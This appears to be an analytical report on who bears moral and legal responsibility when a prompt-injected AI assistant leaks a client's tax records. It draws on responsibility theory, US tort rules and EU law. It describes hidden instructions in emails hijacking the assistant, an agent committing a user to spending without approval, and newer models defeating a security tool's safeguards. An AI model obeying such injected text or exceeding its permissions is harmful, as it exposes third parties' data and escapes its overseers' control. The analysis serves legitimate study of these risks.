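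Despite these problems, holding an employee responsible for what they approve can be fair. An employee who sees one clear question a week, about an unusual message, has the time and information to say no, and so has more control than they would without the prompt. Holding them responsible is fair if a conscientious person doing the whole job, with the real workload, would probably have caught the attack. Otherwise, the prompt shifts blame to the employee for a risk that the firm still controlled.

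Developers also influence how often an assistant asks the user for approval. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's account of the values and behaviour it wants its models to have, lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying and less useful. It also says that Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if someone asks it to. A model can meet both aims if it can tell which actions are dangerous. An assistant that has mistaken a thief's request for a client's can't tell, which is a reason to use ordinary software to determine when approval is needed.

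### Plans and the hijacked assistant

Yao offers a more systematic way to decide when a user is responsible for what an AI agent does. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treats plans as commitments that guide what a person later thinks and does. For Bratman, two people act together when each intends that they do so, their individual plans fit together, they respond to each other, they both stay committed, and all this is common knowledge between them. Yao doesn't think AI systems meet these conditions. But they behave enough like partners that people trust them more and supervise them less, and harm can follow when the agent's actions depart from the person's plan.

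Yao sorts interactions by how the person's plan relates to what the system does. When someone controls each step, as with a calculator, the system is a pure tool and ordinary product law applies. In collaborative planning, either the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the system gives advice and the person carries it out. In autonomous drift, the system changes its own intermediate goals without checking with anyone. The categories apply to stages of an interaction, so a single incident can move from one category to another.

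Sometimes the agent chooses the means, as in an incident the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor. In American law, a client who specifies the result but leaves the methods to the contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. Since an AI agent can't be liable either, Yao would look to the developer or deployer that let it make such commitments without a spending limit or a request for approval.

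Yao applies the legal idea of a "frolic" to drift. An employer is normally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but not, for example, when a delivery driver abandons the round and takes the van to the beach. Similarly, if an agent abandons the user's goal, the user isn't liable for what it does, and the developer is liable for a defective design.

To tell these cases apart, Yao would have courts examine the agent's log for answers to four questions:

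1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful act, as means to an end?
3. Was the act within the permissions that the agent had?
4. Was it a high-risk act that nobody confirmed?

None of Yao's cases involves a hostile outsider, but we can apply the questions to variant A. The employee set the goal of handling the inbox, and the firm had given the assistant permission to open and send files. Sending tax records to a stranger was a high-risk act, and nobody confirmed it. It is harder to tell whether a chain of steps connects the theft to the employee's goal. If the hidden text read like a client's request for documents, answering it was a way of handling the inbox, and the case counts as collaboration. If it was an instruction to forget the inbox and search for tax records, the assistant was pursuing a new goal that the employee had never seen,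 and the case looks like drift.

The employee isn't liable under either heading, because they neither chose the means nor knowingly approved them. That seems right. But the heading matters to the firm. If the case is collaboration, liability may fall on the developer or on the deployer that gave the assistant such broad powers, whereas Yao assigns drift to the developer. The firm's liability could then depend on how the thief worded the email, although the firm made the same choices in both versions. It would be better to treat a hijacked assistant like a clerk deceived by a fraudster while answering the post. The clerk has made a bad mistake but was still doing the job, and it is still fair to ask why the employer let one clerk send out any file without a check.

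The framework has another gap when the victim is someone other than the user. Yao suggests that a user who knowingly switches an agent to an autonomous mode may bear more of the fault, provided that the choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. This works well for the man in Davos, who risked his own money. In the inbox case, the employee would be accepting a risk to the client's privacy without the right to do so. Switching off the approval prompts might make the employee more responsible, but it could not weaken the client's complaint against the firm or the developer. Yao holds that such a choice never permits an agent to act without limits toward third parties.

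### False context and outside text

Developers publish rules about whose instructions a model should act on. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish Claude's "principals", whose instructions it should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests it should take into account. The principals include users and "operators", which this report calls deployers. In variant A, the outsider is not a principal, and the client is a third party. An assistant that sends the client's records to the outsider therefore violates Anthropic's standards in two ways, because it follows someone it had no reason to obey and disregards the interests of the client it harms.

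A principal can also mislead the model. Suppose the employee in variant B uses no clever wording but falsely tells the assistant that a partner in the firm has authorised them to see the records. Askell and Carlsmith trace most foreseeable failures of AI models to harmful values, limited knowledge (including knowledge of the context) or a lack of wisdom. By lying, the employee deliberately causes a failure of knowledge. If the assistant acts sensibly on what it was told, the employee, like someone who shows a bank clerk a forged passport, bears a responsibility for the result that an honest user would not.

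The lie may also give the developer a better defence, because it makes it less clear that anything was wrong with the model. But this depends on how easy the lie was to anticipate. A bank could hardly blame the customer alone if its clerks opened safe-deposit boxes for anyone who claimed to own one. The developer and the firm both know that some users will lie about having permission, and that the assistant cannot ring the partner to check. If the firm still gives access to client files on a user's word alone, that is the firm's own choice.

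The constitution gives Claude much more guidance on such matters than it gives the people who build on Claude or use it. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, criticised the constitution for putting Anthropic at the top of a hierarchy of principals while leaving "thinly specified" what this means for those people. It argued that these features shape how people allocate responsibility.

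OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* describes the order of authority in an earlier version. OpenAI's platform-level rules came first, followed by the developer (OpenAI's word for a company that builds on its models), the user and a set of default guidelines, and the model ignored untrusted data by default. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found this order essentially unchanged. The new version also lists manipulation by third parties as a source of risk separate from harmful instructions by users or developers. Under these rules, the outsider's email should have no authority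 over the assistant.

This doesn't settle how far the assistant should rely on claims in the email. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the Spec explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to infer what people want. An assistant needs to make such inferences to be useful. But suppose the outsider writes, "As your colleague agreed on the phone, the records go to our new address from today." This is a false statement about what the firm wants, and it contains no instruction. A model could refuse every order from outsiders and still send the records because it treated the statement as true.

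OpenAI has a rule that a model should control the side effects of its actions and tell people about them. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also moved this rule down to a level where users can explicitly override it, though the change may make little practical difference. If an employee did override it, a client who had no say could suffer the consequences.

The accountancy firm might cite rules like these to show that it had good reason to trust the model. OpenAI weakens this defence by admitting that the models now in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", a statement that Cornelißen (2026) highlights in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude. The rules are evidence of how the developer wanted its model to treat a stranger's email, but the firm needed the test results to find out how the model actually treats one.

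## When everyone but the attacker took reasonable care

Suppose the firm had read those test results and acted on them. The developer had trained its model against every known kind of attack and reported honestly how often attacks still succeeded. The firm followed official guidance by letting the assistant open only the folders it needed for the job and write only to addresses clients had registered. The employee read each message before it went out. An outsider then broke into the mailbox of the client's business partner, whose address was registered, and sent the firm an email with hidden instructions. The assistant drafted a routine-looking reply that included some of the client's private figures. The employee checked it, saw only information that a business partner would normally receive, and sent it. The client lost £30,000, and the police never found the outsider.

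If the developer, the firm and the employee all took reasonable care, the client can't fairly blame any of them. But it would still seem wrong for all three to say that the leak had nothing to do with them.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn upset the usual way of deciding who is responsible for a machine. An ordinary machine comes with an understanding, often written in a manual, of what it will do. We hold the person who lit a candle responsible if it burns a house down in normal use, and the manufacturer responsible if it explodes. But suppose a lift keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower, and one day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since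 it was installed. Matthias thought that in such cases nobody has enough control for it to be fair to hold them responsible. In his view, society must either accept this gap or give up the machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, arguing that users, developers, deployers and third parties are all hard to blame because none of them has complete control over what an agent does. But blame doesn't require complete control. A poisoner is to blame for a death even though he couldn't control whether the victim would drink the poison. There is no gap in blame here, because the outsider wrote the instructions in order to steal and knew what would happen if they worked. If the outsider is never found, nobody can be punished, but the outsider still deserves punishment, as an uncaught burglar does.

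The client has no one within reach who will explain the leak, prevent another and make good the loss. Catching the outsider would help only in part, because a thief can return money but can't improve the firm's precautions or explain why the firm thought they were good enough. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a similar "accountability gap" when an AI agent's owner has died or is hiding behind shell companies. Someone may well be responsible in such cases, but can't be reached.

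A victim can also be compensated without getting an explanation. Matthias points out that when an accident is nobody's fault, society often spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. If an insurer paid the client £30,000 the next day, the client would still want to know what had happened and whether it could happen again.

### Many hands

Before accepting that nobody else is at fault, the client should check whether the fault is spread across too many people to notice. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), arguing that so many officials contribute to a modern government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* draws on her work when it warns that responsibility for AI agents could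 become too diffuse to have any force.

In a true responsibility gap, further investigation won't find anyone to blame, because nobody met the conditions for blame. In a problem of many hands, where many people contributed to the harm, it may find several who each did something slightly wrong. "The developer took reasonable care" is a claim about hundreds of people, one of whom may have skipped a test.

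Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that investigators often give up too early on finding individuals responsible. In the case of the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, we may find nobody who caused all the environmental harm, but several people who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and one of its chairs later said that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson thinks that choice made the report a worse guide for later officials.

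Even a thorough search may find only mistakes that look trivial beside the harm. Thompson proposes appointing people in advance to look for flaws in how an organisation works, and to fix them or recommend changes. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which tend to conflict because the people who know most are often close to those they oversee. A small accountancy firm could make one partner responsible for reading each new set of test results and disconnecting the assistant if they are bad. Future clients would then know whom to ask, though this wouldn't help the present one.

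### Full responsibility by default

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, proposes a much broader rule for harms that arise when many people, and perhaps some machines, each do something harmless in itself. By default, everyone who helped cause the harm is fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. The idea comes partly from backpropagation, a method of training neural networks that passes an error back through the network to adjust its connections. Floridi similarly wants to pass responsibility back through a group so that the group does better next time. If everyone knows the rule in advance, they have a reason to be careful and to monitor each other.

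The default has exceptions, which Floridi illustrates with two Dutch cases. Cyclists in the Netherlands may ride two abreast but not three, and in 1948 the Supreme Court ruled that when a third cyclist joins two others, all three are fully responsible because any of them can easily correct the violation. Boats on one Dutch river may moor three abreast but not four. When a fourth boat tied up beside three others, the court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to correct the violation.

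The default makes too many people responsible for the leak. The client contributed by hiring the firm, and so starts out fully responsible for their own loss. Floridi would presumably make an exception, but it is not clear on what ground. He says that an agent can escape responsibility by showing that it was not involved, but the three boats were involved and escaped responsibility because they couldn't easily move. If that is the test, responsibility in the cyclist and boat examples depends on who could have prevented the harm and how easily, and we could have asked that without first making everyone responsible.

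Floridi accepts that the rule can be unfair to people who could have done nothing. He calls some of these cases tragic, and says that in others the advance warning partly makes up for the unfairness. But a firm that has already taken every reasonable precaution can respond to a warning only by giving up the assistant. Floridi recognises this danger, noting that a cautious cyclist might decide never to ride beside anyone, and he suggests incentives for taking reasonable risks, comparable to insurance.

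The leak also differs from the cases Floridi's account covers because the outsider's contribution was a crime. Floridi allows that people remain individually responsible for acts that are already wrong, so we could add the outsider's guilt to everyone's default responsibility. But then the employee and the outsider are both "fully responsible" for the same leak, which is false if it means that both deserve blame, since the employee did nothing wrong. It is more plausible if it means only that both should help to put things right, but we would still need to explain why a blameless person should have to help.

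### Too many people to answer

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, separates answering for a harm from deserving blame for it. You are answerable for a harm if you caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. Kiener calls this strict answerability because it doesn't require fault.

The central example, made famous by the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. He would show contempt for the parents if he said it was just bad luck and drove on. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an answer, though it may be short. He should acknowledge his part in the death, explain what happened and assure them that he had been careful.

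Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When we fail to do what we had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver had a duty to avoid hitting people, so once he has hit someone, he has a duty to answer to the victim's parents, even though he took every precaution. Kiener presents strict answerability as the best explanation of what such a driver owes, not as something he has proved.

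In the revised inbox case, the developer, the firm and the employee all contributed to the leak, and each had some duty to guard against it. All three are therefore answerable, and the involvement of others doesn't excuse any of them. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. Even a small contribution makes a person answerable, though someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and it may be right to approach that person first.

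Under Porter and colleagues' account, the client can already question the developer, because the developer foresaw leaks of this kind. Kiener's account matters more for people who could not have foreseen the harm.

Kiener admits that this abundance of responsibility creates a dilemma. After a crash involving a self-driving car, engineers, testers, regulators, designers and the car's user may all be answerable. Nobody can question them all, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick a few. One way out is for someone to volunteer, because it isn't unjust to hold people to a responsibility they have taken on. The dilemma is less serious for the accountancy client, who can write to two organisations and ask each to answer for its staff.

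A critic could object that answering for a harm isn't the kind of responsibility people feared would be missing. David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgment the driver made. Kiener replies that a gap requires a need for responsibility as well as a lack of it. For example, nobody is responsible for how the planets move, but we don't think this leaves a gap. Kiener doubts that we would also need to blame people if they reliably answered for the harms they helped to cause, unless their answers revealed some fault.

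This is a good reply for a careful firm, since blaming the firm would achieve little. It doesn't apply to the outsider, whom the client has every reason to blame and who will never answer. It also leaves the client £30,000 short. Kiener distinguishes strict answerability from strict liability, the legal rule that makes people pay even if they weren't at fault, so the firm could answer fully without having to pay the client anything.

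### Owning a harm without deserving blame

Williams used the lorry driver to describe a feeling he called agent-regret. Anyone who saw the accident might be sad about it, but the driver also wishes his own actions had played no part. We would think less of a driver who felt only what the bystanders felt, even though he had done nothing wrong.

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, makes the related argument that computing professionals have a special connection, which Goetze calls moral entanglement, to the systems they develop, and must take responsibility for the harm those systems cause. Goetze compares them to parents whose child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. The parents didn't pour the gravy and may not deserve blame, but we expect them to apologise, make sure that the cousin isn't hurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger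 at the next table might, they would have failed to grasp something about being a parent.

Goetze prefers this to legal and professional solutions. Strict liability makes somebody pay but leaves open how we should regard that person. A professional code can assign duties, but computing associations have little power to enforce theirs. An expelled member can keep working in the field, unlike a doctor whose profession has found them guilty of malpractice. A code also gives no reason why computing professionals should carry these duties, except that they are well placed to do so. Goetze's account starts from what people already expect of parents and others in similar positions.

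On this view, the developer should not only answer the client's questions but also help find out how the attack worked and try to make the model resist it. The firm is also connected to the harm because it chose the assistant and used it on its clients' papers, so it should warn other clients and help this one limit the damage. Together, the developer and the firm could provide most of what the client will never get from the outsider.

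Taking responsibility can become too easy. Thompson complains that organisations let individuals "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences, and a company can publish an apology and change nothing. The engineer who feels agent-regret may also have no power to repair anything, while the company that has the power feels nothing. The gravy example partly answers both worries, because the parents have to clean up regardless of how they feel, and an apology alone wouldn't be enough. Unlike the parents, a developer profits from putting its model in other people's offices, so it has at least as much reason as they do to help when something goes wrong.

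A careless company might also use this kind of language to present itself as merely unlucky. The client should therefore find out how careful the developer and the firm were before treating an apology from either as coming from a blameless party.

### The tool-maker and the new model

The revised inbox case still involves a kind of attack that everyone knew about. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* describes a thought experiment in which a tool-maker could not have foreseen the problem. The tool-maker builds an AI agent that tests companies' defences by attacking them with permission, and gives it state-of-the-art safeguards against attacking anyone else. Later, the user swaps in a different language model, or the provider upgrades the existing one. The tool hasn't changed, but the new model is more capable and gets past the safeguards. When the tool was built, nobody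 could reasonably have anticipated the new ability or how the model would use it.

The paper argues that blaming the tool-maker would hold it accountable for a time when it had neither the knowledge nor the power that blame requires. The tool-maker contributed to the harm and may still have duties that come with its role, but the case for blame is much weaker. Kiener could add that the tool-maker must still answer to the victims because it had a duty to guard against attacks on outsiders. That seems right, and strict answerability adds most here.

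In the thought experiment, the tool-maker could not have anticipated the change, but few real tool-makers could now claim that. The same paper reports that when a new generation of models arrived around November 2025, one such tool's success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25. Anyone who knows this should expect that a future model may defeat today's safeguards, even without knowing how. Tool-makers could restrict their tools to models they have tested. A determined person could remove that restriction from published code, but the tool-maker would then have a better excuse.

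The accountancy firm could be in the tool-maker's position if the developer upgraded the model overnight. Precautions the firm had already tested might then fail, even though the firm had changed nothing. The firm would be excused only until it had a reasonable chance to learn of the upgrade and test again.

### Using something that nobody can fix

A sceptic might say that the revised inbox case is impossible. Everybody knew the model had a weakness that nobody could remove, so perhaps nobody who released or used it was taking reasonable care.

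One of Matthias's other examples suggests this is too strict. A program diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. It will make mistakes, but its programmers have made it far more likely to alarm a healthy patient than to miss a cancer. Matthias thinks we can't justly hold the programmers responsible for a false alarm if the program's limitations were clear to everyone beforehand. Society has decided to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. By contrast, he says the maker of the adaptive lift might be responsible for selling it if the manual didn't properly warn of the dangers.

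The defence of the cancer program is strong partly because the patients had no better option. Matthias believes we can't do without learning machines, because simpler ones can't handle the tasks we need done. That may be true of diagnosis in remote areas, but people handled the accountancy firm's mail before it had an assistant. The firm therefore has to show that the assistant is useful enough to justify the risk that remains after precautions. It should also make the less harmful mistake more likely, as the cancer program did. Most clients would rather wait a day for a document than have a thief receive it, so the assistant should send nothing when there is doubt about who is asking.

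Matthias denies that statistics settle who is responsible. He says that even if we know 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, this is no guarantee against errors. But the developer and the firm can use a failure rate to judge how much risk they are asking clients to bear, which affects whether they should go ahead. A model that obeys one hostile email in thirty might be good enough to sort newsletters but not to handle tax records.

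Precautions may not be enough for some systems. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* argues that if a hacking tool helps attackers significantly more than defenders, its maker should not release it to the public. The paper also argues that proportionate limits on access to models and tools that attackers could misuse may be justified, at least until defenders are better prepared or reliable controls exist. But such limits can hurt defenders too. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate. Opus refused because of its safeguards, so Hugging Face had to use an openly available model instead.

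The accountancy firm could meet all these conditions even if the client never knew that it used an AI assistant. But the firm couldn't then tell the client that society has accepted the risk, because a client who had known could have asked for a person to handle their file or gone to another firm.

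## How the law divides fault among the parties

If the client sues, a court must decide who bears the loss. Fault matters to that decision, but courts also try to compensate injured people and encourage businesses to take care, using rules that judges and juries can apply to limited evidence. The client can't recover money from a thief who has vanished, so much of the law concerns what the other parties owe when the party most at fault can't be made to pay.

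### Proximate cause

In a negligence claim, the claimant must normally show that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. This test rules out very little, so the law needs a further limit, traditionally called proximate cause. The name is misleading. According to Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, courts often hold defendants liable even when their acts were not the closest to the injury in space or time.

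American courts often consult the Restatements, which summarise the law that judges have made. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, writes them, so a state's courts can decline to follow them. The Third Restatement of Torts (torts are civil wrongs for which a victim can sue) replaces the term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability". Under its section 29, a party is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful.

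Suppose the accountancy firm carelessly gave its assistant access to every client's folder. This was careless because confidential files might get out, so the firm can be liable if files are stolen. If the extra work instead overheated a server and started a fire, the firm's decision would be a but-for cause of the fire, but that carelessness would not make the firm liable for it.

### When another wrongdoer intervenes

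*Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) describes a train driver who carelessly fails to sound the horn before a road crossing. A careless motorist then pushes another car onto the track, and the train kills the person inside. Under an older approach, judges looked for a single final cause and would have held only the motorist liable, even if the horn would have saved the victim. Under section 34 of the Third Restatement, the train driver can be liable too, if such a collision was one of the risks that made it careless not to sound the horn. The jury then divides the damages between the two.

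A later wrong can still relieve the earlier party of liability, but only if it falls outside those risks. Goldberg and Zipursky imagine a defective car that stalls on a train track. In one version, a train driver with plenty of time to stop hits the car out of malice. In another, a sinkhole swallows the car. Under section 34, the carmaker escapes liability in both versions because it could not reasonably have foreseen either event. The driver's malice makes no difference in itself, much as the second enemy's guilt made no difference in the case of the relit bomb. The outsider's email was foreseeable, because developers measure how often such emails succeed, so section 34 would be of little help to the firm and the developer.

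Two other sections help determine whether a defendant was careless. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably permits someone else's misconduct, such as handing car keys to an obviously drunk friend. Under section 37, someone whose conduct created no risk normally owes no duty of care, so a neighbour who holds your spare key has no legal duty to check your door. The firm created a risk when it connected the assistant to the files, so this rule does not exempt it.

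Goldberg and Zipursky argue that these sections of the Restatement, taken together, recommend changing the law instead of describing it. They cite an Illinois court that in 1995 refused to allow a claim against someone who had co-signed a car loan for a careless driver. In 1999 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer over a terrorist bombing. On their reading of the Restatement, both claims could have gone to a jury. The Restatement was written to stop judges from taking such decisions away from juries, but Goldberg and Zipursky reply that nobody has systematically studied whether judges do this too often.

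The change may be smaller than they suggest. Open Casebook notes that even under the Second Restatement, a crime did not relieve the earlier party of liability if that party's conduct was negligent because the crime was likely. It concludes that the Third Restatement reaches much the same results in a different way.

A developer could cite the fertiliser case and ask a judge to dismiss the client's claim before it reaches a jury. The client could reply that terrorists have to turn fertiliser into a bomb, whereas the outsider exploited the assistant while it was doing the job it was sold for. The strength of this reply depends on how the developer marketed its model.

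The kind of loss the client suffered is another obstacle. These sections come from a volume on physical and emotional harm, but the client lost money and privacy. American law imposes no general duty to avoid carelessly causing purely financial loss, although professionals such as accountants owe their own clients a duty of care. The client may therefore have a good claim against the firm but a poor one against the developer, however careless the developer was. Courts limit such claims partly because one careless act can cost a huge number of people money, a reason unrelated to how much blame the developer deserves.

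### Who pays the missing thief's share

Suppose the client overcomes these obstacles and proves a loss of $100,000. The jury puts 60% of the fault on the attacker, 25% on the firm as deployer and 15% on the developer. (These shares are invented.) The police never find the attacker.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues explain the two main rules in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover everything from any one defendant at fault. In their example, a defendant who is 1% at fault may have to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss because the defendant who is 98% at fault has much less money. The victim bears the remaining 1%.

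The Third Restatement also has a special rule for a party whose fault was failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong. That party owes its own share and may also have to pay the intentional wrongdoer's share. Lawyers have called this the "very duty" rule, because the defendant failed in the very duty that should have prevented the wrong.

| Rule | Most the firm can owe | Most the developer can owe | Client can recover |
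|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $25,000 | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Guarding rule, if only the firm had to guard against theft | $85,000 | $15,000 | $100,000 |
| Guarding rule, if both had to | $85,000 | $75,000 | $100,000 |

The client can never collect more than $100,000 in total. If the attacker were found and could pay, the client would recover everything under all of these rules, so the choice of rule matters only when a party at fault is missing or has no money. If the firm goes bankrupt and the client can't collect from the attacker either, the client recovers $15,000 under several liability and $100,000 under joint and several liability. Under the guarding rule, the client recovers $75,000 if the developer also had to guard against theft, and $15,000 if it did not.

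A defendant that pays more than its share can often recover some of the money from the others. If the firm paid the client the full $100,000 under joint and several liability and could recover only the developer's own share of $15,000, the firm would bear $85,000. If a court instead divided the attacker's share between the firm and the developer in the ratio 25 to 15, the firm would bear $62,500 and the developer $37,500.

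The client's own fault may also affect how much the client can recover. Suppose the jury assigned the client 1% of the fault for sending the firm unencrypted tax records. Under comparative negligence, the client would recover $1,000 less. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, even 1% would bar any recovery. Few people would consider the client solely responsible for the loss because of such a small mistake.

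### The motel keycard

*Santelli v. Rahmatullah*, a 2013 Indiana Supreme Court decision reproduced on FindLaw, shows how much the guarding rule can matter. Joseph Pryor robbed and murdered James Santelli, a motel guest, in Santelli's room. The motel's owner had recently hired Pryor as a maintenance man without asking about his criminal record and had given him a master keycard. Pryor quit after two days, and the owner neither took back the card nor deactivated it. There was no evidence that Pryor used the card to enter the room, but the motel's security was poor in other ways, and there had been four armed robberies there in less than four years.

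The jury put damages at $2,070,000 and assigned 97% of the fault to Pryor, 2% to the owner and 1% to Santelli. The owner therefore owed $41,400. Under the guarding rule, the same percentages would have made the owner liable for 99%, or $2,049,300. The trial judge thought the division went against the weight of the evidence and ordered a new trial on the percentages. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld that order but refused to adopt the guarding rule.

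The court's main reason was the state's Comparative Fault Act, which requires juries to consider intentional wrongs when they assign percentages of fault and has replaced joint and several liability in most cases. The Act also bars a defendant from recovering part of the damages from another wrongdoer. The court thought it would be incongruous to make the owner pay Pryor's share when the owner could not recover it. This reasoning supports following the legislature's scheme but does not settle whether the scheme is a good one.

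Courts in Kansas, Florida and Tennessee have refused to let a careless defendant reduce its liability by pointing to an intentional wrong it should have prevented. Some commentators argue that it makes no sense to compare carelessness with intention at all. The Indiana court accepted that juries could make the comparison, and noted that it had once upheld a verdict giving a careless business a larger share of the fault than the attacker. The business had given the attacker the opportunity, and the jury could reasonably have decided that this outweighed his intention.

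When a rule depends on a threshold, the choice of whom to include in the division of fault can change the result. Nguyen and colleagues describe a compromise under which only a defendant with at least 51% of the fault can owe the full damages. If the attacker's share is 60%, the firm's 25% and the developer's 15%, neither company reaches the threshold, so the client recovers $40,000. If the jury has to leave out the attacker, the firm's share rises to 62.5% and the developer's to 37.5%, and the firm can owe the full $100,000 even though neither company's conduct has changed.

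The guarding rule is better justified when the defendant's task was to keep criminals out. Under several liability, the defendant pays less as the jury assigns more of the fault to the criminal. If the jury in the inbox case assigned 97% to the outsider, 2% to the firm and 1% to the developer, the client would recover $3,000, and neither company would have much financial reason to improve its precautions. Under the guarding rule, however, a company can pay a great deal for a small lapse. That may be acceptable if the company can insure against the loss more easily than the client can.

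### Partial liability

Under the usual rules, if a court finds that the firm's carelessness was a proximate cause of the loss, the firm may have to pay all of it, but if the connection is slightly too remote, it pays nothing. Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, argues that a defendant should instead be liable only to the degree that its wrongdoing contributed to causing the loss. He bases this on the idea that tort law is corrective justice, which requires wrongdoers to put right the losses they wrongfully caused. He uses the principle to assess the rules that limit liability and those that divide it among several wrongdoers.

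Such a principle could replace proximate cause, because remoteness would reduce what a party owed instead of removing its liability. In the earlier example, a researcher's publication of a common attack contributed 36% to a leak on Kaiserman's measure. If publishing it was wrong, the researcher would owe $36,000 of a $100,000 loss. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the researcher would owe nothing or, where joint and several liability applied, might owe the full $100,000.

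It seems fairer for a slight difference in remoteness to make a slight difference in what someone pays. Partial liability would also avoid one problem with the Indiana verdict, which is that the jury may have given Pryor 97% of the fault because of his malice. A measure of causal contribution would disregard malice.

Kaiserman's principle has the same drawback for the client as several liability. If the researcher pays $36,000 and the thief is missing, the client loses the other $64,000. A firm that had promised to keep thieves out could likewise pay only for its own contribution and leave its client to bear the thief's. The principle is therefore attractive for deciding what each wrongdoer ought to repair, but much less so for deciding who should bear the loss when one of them is missing. Courts would also need a reliable measure of causal contribution, and philosophers haven't agreed on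 one.

### The European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. According to the explanatory recitals in the text that the Council of the European Union published before the law took effect, a product can be defective because of a cybersecurity vulnerability, for example if it fails to meet a safety requirement. A manufacturer can't make a defective product acceptable just by issuing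 a warning.

A model is not defective just because it sometimes obeys a hostile email. No developer can prevent all such attacks, and under Article 7 a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The client would have to show that this model was less safe than the public could expect. Attack success rates for similar models would be relevant evidence, as would other manufacturers' precautions. The developer could hardly argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness, since that defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available and the industry has known about prompt injection for years.

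If a product is defective, an attacker's involvement does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Article 13 covers damage caused partly by a third party, and the recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. If several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. In the earlier example, the attacker's 60% share would not reduce the client's compensation, provided that the Directive covered the client's loss.

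The EU's Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, damage to certain property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. According to its recitals, purely financial loss and invasion of privacy are not enough by themselves, so the Directive doesn't cover a leak of someone's tax records. If a hostile message made a home assistant turn off the heating in winter and the pipes burst, the homeowner could claim for the damage if the assistant was defective. The homeowner's own fault could reduce the compensation, for example if they had carelessly failed to install a security update.

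The Directive also makes it harder to sort companies into developers and deployers. A firm that develops its own assistant using another company's model counts as the assistant's manufacturer, even if only the firm uses it, and the model's developer counts as the manufacturer of a component. The model's developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the whole assistant, not from the model. Someone who substantially modifies a model outside its developer's control and then puts it on the market also becomes its manufacturer. A person who removes the safeguards from a published model and sells the modified version could therefore be liable for the harm that follows.

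The tax client would have a better claim under the EU's data protection law. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar loss after someone broke into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency and published the personal data of millions of people. The court held that the break-in did not by itself prove that the agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove it was adequate. The agency could not avoid paying compensation just because a criminal had stolen the data, unless it showed that it was in no way responsible for the damage. If the same reasoning applies to the accountancy firm, the firm will need to explain why its assistant could both read strangers' mail and send out tax records.

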